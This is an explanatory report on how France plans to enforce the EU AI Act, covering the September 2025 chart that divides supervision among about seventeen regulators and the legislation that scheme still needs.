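# How France plans to enforce the EU AI Act: the sectoral scheme coordinated by the DGCCRF

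## What the AI Act requires of France, and the plan announced in September 2025

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. The European Commission enforces some of them, and the member states enforce the rest. Each state must name the public bodies that will check AI systems on its territory and act against those that break the rules.

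France plans to give this work to existing regulators. On 9 September 2025, its economy ministry published a draft scheme that shares supervision among about seventeen bodies, including the data protection authority, the medicines agency and the banking supervisor. The DGCCRF, the ministry's directorate for competition, consumer affairs and fraud control, would coordinate their operations. The scheme needs an act of Parliament to take legal effect, and Parliament had not passed one as of early December 2026.

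### Which AI the Act regulates

The Act's duties get heavier as the risk rises. The Ministère de l'Économie's *Règlement européen sur l’IA*, an August 2026 guide for the public, lists four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none.

The AI Act bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, and Article 5 lists them. One example is software that infers employees' emotions from their webcams, which an employer may use only for medical or safety reasons.

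High-risk AI systems are legal, but their makers must manage risks, govern their data, write technical documentation, provide for human oversight and have each system's conformity assessed, as Wery explains in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Two annexes determine what counts as high-risk. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. AI is high-risk if it works as a safety component in a product covered by one of those laws and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. An example would be a controller that stops lift doors from closing on someone. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, so software that ranks job applicants is high-risk.

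Article 50 sets transparency obligations for limited-risk systems. A company that supplies a chatbot for a shop's website, for example, must design it so that customers know they are talking to a machine, and companies that offer image generators must mark the output as artificial.

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter, outside the four levels. Such a model is a trained network that can do many different tasks, like the language model underneath a chatbot. The chatbot itself, with its interface and settings, is an AI *system*. Much of the division of labour between Brussels and Paris depends on this distinction.

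### What each state has to set up

Article 70 requires every member state to name at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority. The notifying authority approves and monitors the "notified bodies", the organisations that certify high-risk systems before they go on sale. The market surveillance authority deals with systems already on the market or in use. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it takes complaints from anyone, can access a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, and can order corrections and impose penalties.

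A state that names several market surveillance authorities must pick one of them as its single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states. *Who Oversees AI in the EU*, a study of national preparations in July 2025, notes that the Act mentions this role only briefly and does not define its tasks. France therefore has some freedom to decide how much its contact point coordinates.

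States must also give their authorities enough money, staff and technical resources. They must write their own rules on penalties and open at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can develop and test AI before selling it.

Most member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities, and the Commission may open infringement proceedings against them. A week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU* counted 21 states that had not submitted an implementing law and 13 that had not announced any authorities. France was among the 13, reportedly because its administrations could not agree on how to divide the powers. In April 2026, the Commission's list of single points of contact still showed none for France and 18 other countries.

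Article 74 limits France's choice of market surveillance authorities. For AI in most Annex I products, the default authority is the body that already polices the product. A state may choose another if it ensures coordination with the sector's own regulator. Financial supervisors likewise oversee the high-risk AI that banks and insurers use in their regulated services, and the data protection authority is the default for police, border and court uses. Much of the French scheme's sectoral structure therefore comes from EU law. France's main choices concern the areas Article 74 leaves open, such as recruitment, education, the transparency obligations and most of the prohibited practices.

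France's preference for existing bodies is also typical in Europe. In the 14 national plans that *Who Oversees AI in the EU* could examine, governments mostly relied on institutions they already had and spread market surveillance across more bodies than the notifying role.

### What the AI Office takes over

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise AI systems. The original Act had one overlap. If the same company had developed both a system and the model it was built on, Article 75 gave the AI Office powers to "monitor and supervise" that system too, according to the older wording reproduced on the unofficial site *EU AI Act*. That sentence did not exclude the national authorities.

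Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, settled the matter in the AI Office's favour. Under the new Article 75, the office is "exclusively competent" where one company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. It also has exclusive competence over AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

The first of these groups has exceptions that matter to French regulators. National authorities still supervise AI used in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. They also supervise systems provided by police forces, border agencies and financial institutions, where the Act's special rule for those bodies covers them.

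When a company trains a large model and offers its own chatbot built on it, only the AI Office supervises that company. A French authority supervises a start-up in Lyon that builds a recruitment tool on a model licensed from another company. A French authority also supervises a French employer that only uses the first company's chatbot, because the AI Office's exclusive powers cover a system's users only when they are also its provider or belong to the provider's group.

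A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the AI Office can still send the office a reasoned request to look into it, through the single point of contact. The office then has four months to say whether it will act. The amended Article 77 sets up a similar procedure within each country, under which a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body, requests a system's documentation from the market surveillance authority. Both procedures depend on designations that France has not yet completed.

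### New dates and a new ban

The European Parliament approved the amending regulation on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification de la mise en œuvre de règles harmonisées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The regulation entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply. The calendar is now as follows.

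| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Deadline for naming national authorities; duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency obligations |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for sexual deepfakes and child abuse material; marking duty for generators that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for a national regulatory sandbox |
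| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties, Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties, Annex I products |

The preamble on EUR-Lex lists late technical standards and "the delayed establishment of national competent authorities" among the reasons for the postponement. France is one of the countries that were late to establish their authorities. It has also gained from the postponement, since its future authorities have at least another year before the heaviest part of their work begins.

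Older systems are treated even more leniently. The provider of a recruitment tool already on sale in November 2027 can keep selling it, including new copies, without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

The amending regulation also added a prohibition to the Act. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament and Council had in mind "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked.

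A company breaks the rule if it offers a system built for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. Someone who uses a system professionally breaks the rule only if they set out to make such material. The ban does not cover cartoonish depictions or images that show no intimate parts or sexual acts.

Enforcement follows the division described above. If a large developer's image generator runs on its own model and lets such pictures through, the AI Office is responsible for the case against the developer. A national authority would normally handle a case against a small nudification app that runs on someone else's model.

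### The announcement of 9 September 2025

France published its plan as a one-page chart a little over five weeks after the deadline. DWF (2025), a law firm, reported in its autumn client newsletter that the economy and finance ministry had unveiled the list of competent authorities. The National Assembly had voted out François Bayrou's government the day before the plan was published, and he resigned on the day of publication. Éric Lombard, the economy minister, and Clara Chappaz, the minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, were leaving office with him. By August 2026, the Ministère de l'Économie listed Roland Lescure and Anne Le Hénanff among its ministers.

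The chart assigns kinds of AI to authorities. It gives strategic coordination to the DGE, the ministry's directorate general for enterprise, while the DGCCRF has the operational role. According to a line at the bottom, the whole plan depends on Parliament passing a bill. A legal commentary published on Mondaq that autumn also pointed out this condition. The present bill went to the Council of Ministers on 25 November 2026, and its official file is on Vie publique under the title *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d’adaptation au droit de l’Union européenne*.

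The chart of the scheme spells out only one of the usual justifications for it, the pooling of expertise. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, a state centre of data scientists and engineers, would give the authorities what the Mondaq commentary translates as a "pool of shared technical expertise" for checking AI systems. This makes sense if the authorities that supervise products such as lifts or pleasure boats are unlikely to employ many people who can examine a neural network.

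The other two justifications are inferences from the chart's design. Every body on the chart already existed, so France would not have to create a new agency. And a medical device manufacturer would deal with the medicines agency on AI as it does on everything else, although Article 74 already makes that the default.

The seventeen bodies in such a scheme may interpret the same law differently. In the preamble to the 2026 regulation, the European Parliament and Council ask the Commission and national authorities to avoid overlaps, inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement. Several uses on the French chart have two authorities and a few have three, and whether this sharing works will depend on the coordinators.

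Le Hénanff set out the government's wider approach to AI before the Senate's economic affairs committee on 4 November 2026. According to Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi* (2026), she defended a French "third way" that would be sustainable, inclusive and sovereign, without dependence on American or Chinese models, and wanted public purchasing to favour European suppliers. This industrial policy barely addresses who should police AI, but it fits a scheme that puts the directorate responsible for promoting French business in charge of strategy.

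The law has also changed since the chart was published. The chart lists machinery among the high-risk products, but the 2026 regulation took machinery out of the AI Act's ordinary high-risk regime, and the Commission must now write equivalent safety requirements into the EU's separate machinery law. The authorities listed for transparency and manipulation no longer supervise the providers that now answer only to the AI Office. The chart covers only the practices prohibited by the original Act, so it names no authority to enforce the ban on sexual deepfakes.

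## Which authority would supervise which uses of AI

The September 2025 chart has 34 lines, one for each use of AI, in four blocks: prohibited practices, transparency obligations and the two annexes of high-risk systems. *EU AI Act Implementation*, an analysis on the website AI-Regulation.com, counted 17 authorities. CNIL, the independent data protection authority, would supervise 15 uses, the DGCCRF 14, and Arcom, the regulator of audiovisual and digital communication, seven. No other body would supervise more than three.

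The seventeen authorities include three courts and the security officials of two ministries. They do not include the DGE, ANSSI or PEReN, which would coordinate or give technical help.

Half of the chart's lines, 17 in all, list more than one authority. Three of them divide the work by a stated rule, such as who uses the system. A fourth pairs the two ministries' security officials, presumably each for their own ministry's sectors. The other 13 only list two or three authorities.

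### Prohibited practices

| Practice | Authority |
|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | DGCCRF, Arcom |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities (age, disability, social or economic situation) | DGCCRF, Arcom |
| Social scoring | DGCCRF, CNIL |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | CNIL |
| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping | CNIL |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | CNIL |
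| Using biometrics to infer race, political opinions or beliefs | CNIL |
| Real-time remote biometric identification by police | CNIL |

The first two practices resemble the unfair selling that the DGCCRF already polices. The DGCCRF and Arcom would be responsible for a case in which an app used AI to find people in debt and push them into ruinous loans. Arcom is probably included because much of this manipulation would reach people through online services.

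Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or more harshly than their behaviour warrants. A company could do this to its customers, which would explain why the scheme assigns social scoring to the DGCCRF as well as CNIL.

CNIL alone would supervise the other five practices. The last of these, which includes live facial recognition in public places, is only partly banned. Police may use it for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person, and must notify both the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. In France, both notifications would go to CNIL.

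### Transparency obligations

| Situation | Authority |
|---|---|
| AI that interacts directly with people | DGCCRF, Arcom |
| AI that generates audio, images, video or text | DGCCRF, Arcom |
| Emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | CNIL |
| Deepfakes | DGCCRF, Arcom |
| AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Arcom |

The second and fourth lines look similar but apply to different parties. The marking duty on the second line applies to the company that supplies an image generator. The fourth line applies to the advertising agency that uses the generator to make a deepfake, which must tell viewers that the picture is not genuine. The DGCCRF and Arcom would supervise both duties.

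Where emotion recognition is legal, for instance in a shop that gauges customers' reactions to a display, whoever uses the system must tell the people exposed to it. CNIL would check that they do.

The last line is the only one that Arcom would supervise alone. It would cover, for example, a website that publishes AI-written summaries of election results. The publisher must disclose that AI wrote the text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Most newspapers could rely on that exception. Arcom mainly regulates broadcasters and online platforms and has much less to do with the written press, so this role is still somewhat outside its usual work.

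Companies must already obey the prohibitions and the transparency obligations. These make up 13 of the chart's 34 lines and involve only CNIL, the DGCCRF and Arcom. The other fourteen bodies appear only under high-risk AI, where the main duties have not started yet, so the first three authorities would have nearly all the immediate work if Parliament passed the scheme now.

### Sensitive uses in Annex III

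| Use | Authority |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | CNIL |
| Critical infrastructure | Senior defence and security officials of two ministries |
| Education and vocational training | CNIL for education; DGCCRF for vocational training |
| Employment and management of workers | CNIL |
| Access to essential private and public services | ACPR for financial services from financial institutions; CNIL otherwise |
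| Law enforcement | CNIL |
| Border control | CNIL |
| Administration of justice | Conseil d'État, Cour de cassation and Cour des comptes for systems that judicial authorities put into service or use; CNIL otherwise |
| Democratic processes | CNIL, Arcom |

According to Mondaq, the officials responsible for critical infrastructure belong to the economy and finance ministry and the ministry of territorial planning and ecological transition. They would supervise AI used as a safety component in, for example, an electricity grid or a water supply. These officials already handle the security of vital installations in their ministries' sectors and, unlike CNIL or Arcom, are part of the government.

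In education, the CNIL would supervise software that grades school exams, while the DGCCRF would supervise software that grades trainees on a vocational course such as bookkeeping. This is probably because firms sell vocational training to the public, and the DGCCRF already investigates misleading offers in that market.

In the "essential services" category, the ACPR, which supervises banks and insurers, would supervise credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. CNIL would supervise the rest, including software that decides who qualifies for a welfare benefit or ranks emergency calls by urgency.

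Under the scheme, the Conseil d'État (the highest administrative court), the Cour de cassation (the highest court for civil and criminal cases) and the Cour des comptes (the national audit court) would supervise the AI that courts use. This keeps supervision inside the judiciary. The AI Act forbids market surveillance that interferes with judges' independence, and a regulator that inspected a judge's research software could come close to doing so. CNIL would still supervise the systems that courts do not use themselves, such as an AI tool at a private mediation service.

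The line on democratic processes covers AI intended to influence how people vote. CNIL is concerned with the personal data used to target voters, and Arcom with what voters see and hear.

### Products in Annex I

| Product | Authority |
|---|---|
| Machinery | Labour directorate (DG Travail), agriculture ministry, DGCCRF |
| Toys | DGCCRF |
| Pleasure boats and personal watercraft | Maritime affairs directorate (DGAMPA) |
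| Lifts | Housing and planning directorate (DGALN) |
| Equipment for explosive atmospheres | Risk prevention directorate (DGPR) |
| Radio equipment | Frequency agency (ANFR), DGCCRF |
| Pressure equipment | DGPR, DGCCRF |
| Cableways | Transport infrastructure directorate (DGITM) |
| Personal protective equipment | DG Travail, agriculture ministry, DGCCRF |
| Gas appliances | DGPR |
| Medical devices | Medicines agency (ANSM), DGCCRF |
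| In vitro diagnostic devices | ANSM, DGCCRF |

This block mostly follows the default in Article 74. For example, a company that sells software for spotting tumours in scans would answer to the ANSM and the DGCCRF for its compliance with the AI Act's requirements.

Cars, trains and aircraft are missing because most of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. The EU writes the equivalent requirements into its transport laws. Machinery has been handled similarly since the 2026 amendments, so the machinery line is out of date.

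Several of these directorates appear on only one line of the chart and may see very few AI cases in a year. The law firm Goodwin (2025) expects the scheme's success to depend on how fast the authorities develop AI skills and how well they coordinate. That seems right, and the bodies with the fewest cases will have the least reason to hire specialists.

### Why CNIL has the most

Under Article 74(8) of the AI Act, a state must choose its data protection authority, or another body with equivalent guarantees of independence, to supervise AI in policing, border control, justice and democratic processes. The same rule applies to biometric systems used for those purposes. It accounts for four of CNIL's 15 lines completely and the biometrics line in part.

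France chose to give CNIL the other ten: six prohibited practices, the notices about emotion recognition, and the uses of AI in education, employment and essential services. Most of them involve software that uses personal data to classify or evaluate people. CNIL would often have a case under data protection law anyway, so assigning them to another regulator would have meant two investigations of the same system.

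In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which includes CNIL and its EU counterparts, recommended that member states appoint data protection authorities to supervise the uses in Article 74(8) and consider them for the rest of Annex III. France followed most of that advice. The board also wanted these authorities to serve as the single points of contact, but France's plan gives that role to the DGCCRF.

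The CNIL was never likely to be the sole supervisor, though. In March 2025 a committee of the National Assembly adopted *Amendement n° CS224* (Terlier and Bothorel, 2025), which reversed Senate changes to one article of a business simplification bill. The two deputies called the changes premature because the AI Act already divides supervision among several national authorities.

### Three examples

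One product could involve three authorities. The Lyon start-up, for example, builds a recruitment tool on another company's model. CNIL would supervise the tool because ranking job applicants is a high-risk use under the employment line of the chart. The labour directorate, which the chart lists for machinery and protective equipment, would have no role. If the start-up added a chatbot to interview candidates, it would have to make clear to them that they are talking to a machine, and the DGCCRF and Arcom would supervise that duty. If the tool also tried to read emotions from candidates' faces, CNIL would handle that as a possible prohibited practice.

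The ACPR would supervise software that a bank builds for itself to score mortgage applicants, because the bank is a financial institution providing a financial service. CNIL could still act under data protection law, for instance if the bank used data it had no right to hold. Software that scores companies or only detects fraud is not high-risk under the AI Act's credit-scoring heading.

The supervising authority depends on the type of company. If a shop that is not a regulated lender scored customers before letting them pay in instalments, CNIL would be responsible. Responsibility is less clear for a software firm that sells credit scores to banks. The ACPR would supervise the banks' use of the scores, but the chart's wording suggests that CNIL might supervise the firm's compliance with its own duties as the provider.

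The DGCCRF would supervise high-risk AI in toys, but this may cover few of the talking toys that worry parents. The software that lets a doll chat with children through a language model is not usually a safety component, so it would often fall outside the high-risk rules.

Other rules would still apply. The doll's maker must design it so that its users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, which it may well not be to a four-year-old. If the doll played on a child's attachment in a way likely to cause significant harm, the maker could be breaking the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age. The DGCCRF and Arcom would share supervision of both rules. CNIL would deal with any recordings of the child's voice under data protection law. A French expert commission's report on the Élysée website has a section on AI toys as a new source of vulnerability, in a chapter that also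 covers emotional attachment to chatbots.

### The separate list of fundamental rights bodies

Article 77 of the AI Act requires each member state to publish a separate list of the public bodies that enforce fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. These bodies do not become market surveillance authorities, and their right to request documents covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III.

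A woman who believes the recruitment tool ranked her lower because of her sex could complain to an equality body. In France that would be the Défenseur des droits, the independent defender of rights, which does not appear on the September 2025 chart. An equality body on the Article 77 list could ask CNIL, as the market surveillance authority, for the tool's documentation. If the documents were not enough, it could ask CNIL to organise a technical test. CNIL would decide whether the start-up had broken the AI Act, and the equality body would handle the discrimination complaint.

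The same institution can have both roles. CNIL supervises AI on the chart and also enforces a fundamental right, the protection of personal data.

### The 2026 bill and the ban on sexual deepfakes

The bill of 25 November 2026 has 52 articles, covering the AI Act and such distant subjects as foreign investment and environmental crime, according to *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l’avenir incertain* in actuEL Direction juridique. The September 2025 chart is the latest allocation of AI uses to authorities found for this report, and the bill may differ from it.

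The chart predates the ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material. Clubic's *Loi sur l'IA* (2026) described the ban as one of the two main measures in the 2026 revision. We found no French authority responsible for enforcing it.

The chart's existing assignments could support giving nudification apps either to the DGCCRF and Arcom or to CNIL. The DGCCRF and Arcom are assigned deepfakes under the transparency obligations, and a nudification app is also a product sold to consumers online. CNIL is assigned most of the prohibited practices, and a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data. Making all three responsible would fit the pattern of the chart, but a victim who wants an app taken down quickly would be better served by one authority with clear responsibility.

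## How the DGCCRF and the DGE would coordinate, and who leads the bodies

The scheme would have two coordinators, the DGCCRF for operations and the DGE for strategy. When several authorities are responsible for the same use of AI, the coordinators would decide which one takes a case and keep them from interpreting the same rule differently.

### What each coordinator would do

The copy of the chart hosted by Edition Multimédia lists two further tasks for each directorate.

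| Task | DGCCRF | DGE |
|---|---|---|
| Contact role | Single point of contact under the AI Act | Single liaison office under Regulation 2019/1020 |
| Role at the AI Board | Represents the market surveillance authorities in a subgroup | Represents France |

The AI Board advises the Commission and the member states on applying the AI Act, and each state has one representative on it. A DGE official would present France's view there, for example when the board discussed guidelines on manipulative AI. National authorities compare cases in the subgroup. If the medicines agency wanted to know how German regulators treat a certain kind of diagnostic software, the DGCCRF would probably ask there.

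The single liaison office is older than the AI Act. Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products, requires every member state to have one. The office presents the common position of the state's authorities and helps them work with authorities abroad. The chart shows it in SQUALPI, a unit of the DGE.

An Italian authority with a question about a French lift controller could therefore write to either the DGE's liaison office or the DGCCRF's contact point. Goodwin's *French Governance of the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025) describes the single contact point as a chance to simplify things for companies, but foreign authorities may find the arrangement less simple.

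The line between "strategic" and "operational" could also be hard to draw. If CNIL and the ACPR disagreed about whether a type of credit check counts as high-risk, resolving one lender's case would look operational, but the answer would affect every lender in France. The roles overlap further because Article 65 of the AI Act requires each state's representative on the board to have the power to promote consistency among its national authorities, which would give the DGE some responsibility for coordination inside France.

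CNIL and Arcom are independent of the government, so neither directorate could give them orders. The directorates would coordinate them mostly by circulating cases, calling meetings and persuading them.

### One complaint, step by step

Suppose Parliament has passed the scheme as shown in the chart, and a man in Lille complains about a budgeting app. Its chatbot posed as a human adviser, inferred that he was in debt and persuaded him to take out several ruinous loans. A small French company built the app on a model licensed from another firm. The case involves the duty to tell users they are dealing with a chatbot and the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. The DGCCRF and Arcom share responsibility for enforcing both.

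EU law determines some of the next steps. The 2026 bill may fill some of the gaps in the right-hand column, but it is not yet in force.

| Step | What EU law settles | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The man complains | Anyone may complain to the relevant market surveillance authority | Which website or office takes complaints about AI |
| 2. Someone checks whether the case belongs to the AI Office | It does if the app's maker or its group also built the model, or if the app is part of a very large platform | Who in France makes this check |
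| 3. One authority takes the lead | Nothing | Whether the DGCCRF or Arcom leads, and who decides |
| 4. Experts test the chatbot | The authorities need adequate technical resources | How they book outside experts, and whose case comes first |
| 5. The authorities share evidence | They must protect trade secrets | Which files they may exchange, and how |
| 6. The authorities decide | They must alert the Commission and other states if a risky system is also in use abroad | Who signs the decision, and what happens if they disagree |
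| 7. The man learns the result | Nothing | Whether anyone must reply to him, and by when |

The DGCCRF could use its existing SignalConso website for the first step. Consumers filed 461,936 reports there in 2025, 68% more than in 2023, according to the DGCCRF's *Rapport d'activité 2025*. French administrative law also requires a public body to forward a complaint that falls under another body's responsibility. This rule helps if the man writes to the medicines agency by mistake, but not if two authorities have the right to act.

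A rule for the third step would not be hard to write. The DGCCRF could take apps that sell something, and Arcom could take those that mainly publish or broadcast. However, the DGCCRF is listed on 12 of the 13 lines that name several authorities without dividing the work, so the coordinator would nearly always have an interest in how the work is divided.

Article 85 of the AI Act requires authorities to take complaints like the man's into account in their checks, under procedures they set themselves, but it does not guarantee him a decision or set a deadline. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, he could go to court if the authority left him without news for three months.

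Until Parliament acts, his best option is consumer law, which the DGCCRF already applies to apps. In December 2025 it published the results of its checks on nine popular apps for tracking periods and fertility. The checks led to four demands to comply with the rules on medical devices and four orders against misleading practices.

### Technical help from ANSSI and PEReN

In the fourth step, investigators would need to find out how the chatbot behaves. PEReN's data scientists could run hundreds of scripted conversations, half of them with simulated customers in debt, and compare the loans the chatbot recommends. ANSSI specialises in security, so it would be better placed to examine whether attackers could tamper with the AI in an electricity grid.

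The chart gives no such detail. Because neither body would be a market surveillance authority, PEReN could only report that the chatbot steers people in debt towards worse loans. The DGCCRF or Arcom would have to decide whether that broke the law.

INESIA, the institute for AI evaluation and security that France launched in 2025, does not appear on the chart. It brings ANSSI and PEReN together with research and testing bodies to study advanced AI.

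### Whether there are enough specialists

*EU AI Act Implementation* presents the shared pool as an answer to tight budgets and a possible shortage of talent, since every authority would have the same access to experts. The argument is a good one in the case of authorities with few AI cases, such as the directorate that supervises cableways.

Article 70 requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with in-depth knowledge of AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights. France might be able to meet that requirement partly through the pooled expertise of ANSSI and PEReN, but someone at the cableways directorate would still have to recognise an AI problem, ask the right question and understand the reply.

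The DGCCRF has far more people, but also far more to do. Its 2,938 staff in 2025 handled everything from dangerous toys to late payments between companies. They inspected 57,835 businesses and websites that year, 14% fewer than in 2023. The DGCCRF explains that its investigations have become longer and more complex and need more expertise, and AI cases would add to that trend.

The directorate is setting up a unit for data and AI, which should help with its own cases and with coordination. The shortage of specialists is probably still the scheme's biggest practical weakness, and it would affect the DGCCRF, CNIL and Arcom first.

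### Overlap, and the Digital Services Act precedent

Critics of the scheme also worry about overlap. Goodwin warns that authorities may interpret the AI Act differently and that companies active in several sectors will have to deal with several authorities. *EU AI Act Implementation* also says responsibilities need to be clearly divided, but notes that most companies would keep their usual regulators. Those regulators also know the dangers in their sectors. The medicines agency, for example, knows how a faulty scanner can harm a patient.

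France faced a smaller version of this problem with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In May 2024, a French law divided enforcement of the act among Arcom, CNIL and the DGCCRF. Broadly, CNIL enforces the limits on targeted advertising, the DGCCRF oversees online marketplaces, and Arcom handles most of the rest and coordinates the three.

The heads of the three bodies signed a cooperation agreement on 27 June 2024, as Arcom's *Mise en œuvre du règlement européen sur les services numériques* (2024) reports. The agreement (Arcom, *Convention de coopération*, 2024) sets out each body's remit, including the DGCCRF's existing surveillance of online commerce.

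The precedent fits the AI Act quite well, because the same three bodies would enforce all the prohibitions and transparency obligations. They are also the only authorities on seven of the 13 lines where the work is not divided, so a second three-way agreement could divide it for those seven uses, including the budgeting app. The DGCCRF would have to reach separate agreements on the other six, which are all products. It already signed cooperation protocols with the environment agency and the financial markets regulator in 2025.

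The Digital Services Act also requires a coordinator that receives a complaint within another national authority's remit to pass it on. The AI Act has no such rule, but France could write the same one into its own law for AI.

Existing meetings between regulators would not be enough for this coordination. France's independent authorities meet twice a year, and since late 2024 a working group has met every quarter to compare how they use AI in their own work, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Inter-regulator cooperation* (2026). Comparing their own use of AI is different from supervising other people's, and the DGCCRF and the DGE are not independent authorities.

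Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French think tank, attributes the coherent application of the GDPR partly to the European network of data protection authorities. The AI Board's subgroup could similarly help ensure the AI Act is applied consistently, but it could not decide whether the DGCCRF or Arcom should take a particular case in France.

### Coordination by a ministry

France's scheme for the AI Act differs most from its scheme for the Digital Services Act in who coordinates it. Arcom, the coordinator under the Digital Services Act, is independent, whereas the directors of the DGCCRF and the DGE answer to ministers.

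France's choice of directorates under ministers' authority is probably lawful. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", which on a strict reading would rule out such directorates. However, the Act has no general ban on taking instructions from other public authorities, whereas the Digital Services Act imposes one on its coordinators and requires their "complete independence". The AI Act also makes existing product regulators, many of which are parts of ministries, the default supervisors of AI in their products.

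The DGE would not decide cases itself. Sensitive areas such as policing and border control would go to the CNIL, which is independent.

The practical concern about impartiality is harder to dismiss. If the company behind the budgeting app had received a grant from the economy ministry as a promising start-up, the DGCCRF would be investigating a company that its own ministry supported. The DGE, whose job is to promote French business, would be coordinating strategy. Officials might handle the case fairly, but competitors would have reason to wonder whether they had. It would help to give Arcom the lead in such cases, and to have a written rule barring ministers from giving instructions in individual investigations.

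### Who leads the bodies

Three ministers, all of whom took office in October 2025, have a direct interest in the scheme. Roland Lescure is responsible for the economy, finance, and industrial, energy and digital sovereignty. Serge Papin is responsible for small businesses, commerce and purchasing power, and Anne Le Hénanff for AI and digital affairs. The economy minister presented the new bill to the Council of Ministers, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026*.

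Sarah Lacoche, the DGCCRF's director general, signed the Digital Services Act agreement for the directorate in 2024, alongside Marie-Laure Denis for CNIL and Roch-Olivier Maistre for Arcom. Martin Ajdari succeeded Maistre in early 2025. That year, Denis was still president of CNIL, Thomas Courbe headed the DGE and Vincent Strubel headed ANSSI, though some of them may have changed jobs since.

In November 2025 the DGCCRF presented the planned French arrangements to privacy professionals at a congress in Brussels. In its report for 2025, Papin wrote that the new data and AI unit would let the directorate take an active part in applying the AI Act, for which it "should" become the coordinating authority. Lacoche wrote in the same report that AI would take up a growing share of the directorate's work, and that she expected the bill to come up for examination within months.

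## The legislation the scheme still needs

The September 2025 chart gives nobody any legal power. The AI Act's prohibitions and transparency obligations bind companies directly, because an EU regulation needs no French law to take effect. Enforcing them, however, depends on national law. Regulation 2019/1020 on product checks leaves each state to give its market surveillance authorities their powers, such as inspecting premises without warning or buying a product under a false name. Article 99 of the AI Act also leaves the states to write their own rules on penalties. French constitutional law generally requires a statute before officials can use such powers or impose heavy fines.

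If a DGCCRF inspector demanded a company's technical documents today and cited only the AI Act, the company could probably refuse.

### The bill of November 2025

The government first planned to name the AI authorities and divide the work between them in Article 24 of the November 2025 DDADUE bill, an omnibus bill that adapts French law to many EU texts at once. It removed those provisions before sending the bill to Parliament.

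The DGE's explanation appears in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires économiques*, a Senate committee report by Duplomb, Gremillet and Housseau (2026). The DGE said that the Conseil d'État, which also advises the government on its bills, had found that the AI provisions were unfinished and that nothing in them prevented several authorities from punishing a company for the same act.

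The second objection concerns the principle of *non bis in idem*, which protects people and companies from being punished twice for one offence. Under the chart, the DGCCRF and Arcom could, for example, each open a case over the Lille man's budgeting app and fine its maker. Article 99 requires an authority to take earlier fines into account when it sets the amount, but it does not clearly rule out a second fine.

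Time pressure may also have contributed to the delay. *EU AI Act Implementation* cites an article in the French news outlet Contexte whose headline linked the delay to deadlines for adopting other EU laws. That explanation is consistent with the complaint about an unfinished draft.

The remaining text of Article 24 was a placeholder that added one article to a 2004 law on the digital economy, stating that AI systems are subject to the AI Act, which was already true. The next article of the bill did make a working designation. It named Arcep, the telecoms regulator, as the authority for the EU's Data Act and set out its powers to investigate and punish.

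The Senate's economic affairs committee adopted the placeholder unchanged on 4 February 2026, but wanted the government to table the missing provisions before the full Senate debated the bill. The committee's summary, the Sénat's *Ddadue 2026* (2026), said it was indispensable for senators to be able to debate how the work was divided.

The government then tabled a series of amendments. Marie-Lise Housseau, the senator responsible for the digital articles, welcomed them on 17 February, according to the Sénat's *Adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne* (2026), the summary record of the debate. She told the chamber that France could not apply the AI Act without designated authorities and called the proposed system complex but coherent. The committee had also noted that many of the authorities would have to work hard to acquire AI expertise.

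The DGE had given the committee a rule of thumb for dividing up the prohibited practices. CNIL would take those that involve personal data, Arcom those that involve exploitation or manipulation, and the DGCCRF those that harm consumers. This rule explains the division more clearly than the chart does, but it would not settle whether Arcom or the DGCCRF should take the Lille case, in which the app harmed a consumer by manipulating him.

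Article 63 of the bill, on work equipment and protective gear, would let inspectors record breaches of the AI Act. They could also order an accredited body to check a piece of equipment if they had serious doubts about it. A company that withheld information would risk a fine of €50,000. Pascale Gruny, who reported on the article for the social affairs committee, said employers were worried, and she asked the minister to reassure them.

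The full Senate passed the bill at first reading on 18 February, according to the Senate's adopted text. Any designations in the bill would take effect only after Parliament gave it final approval, which actuEL Direction juridique reported on 3 December had still not happened.

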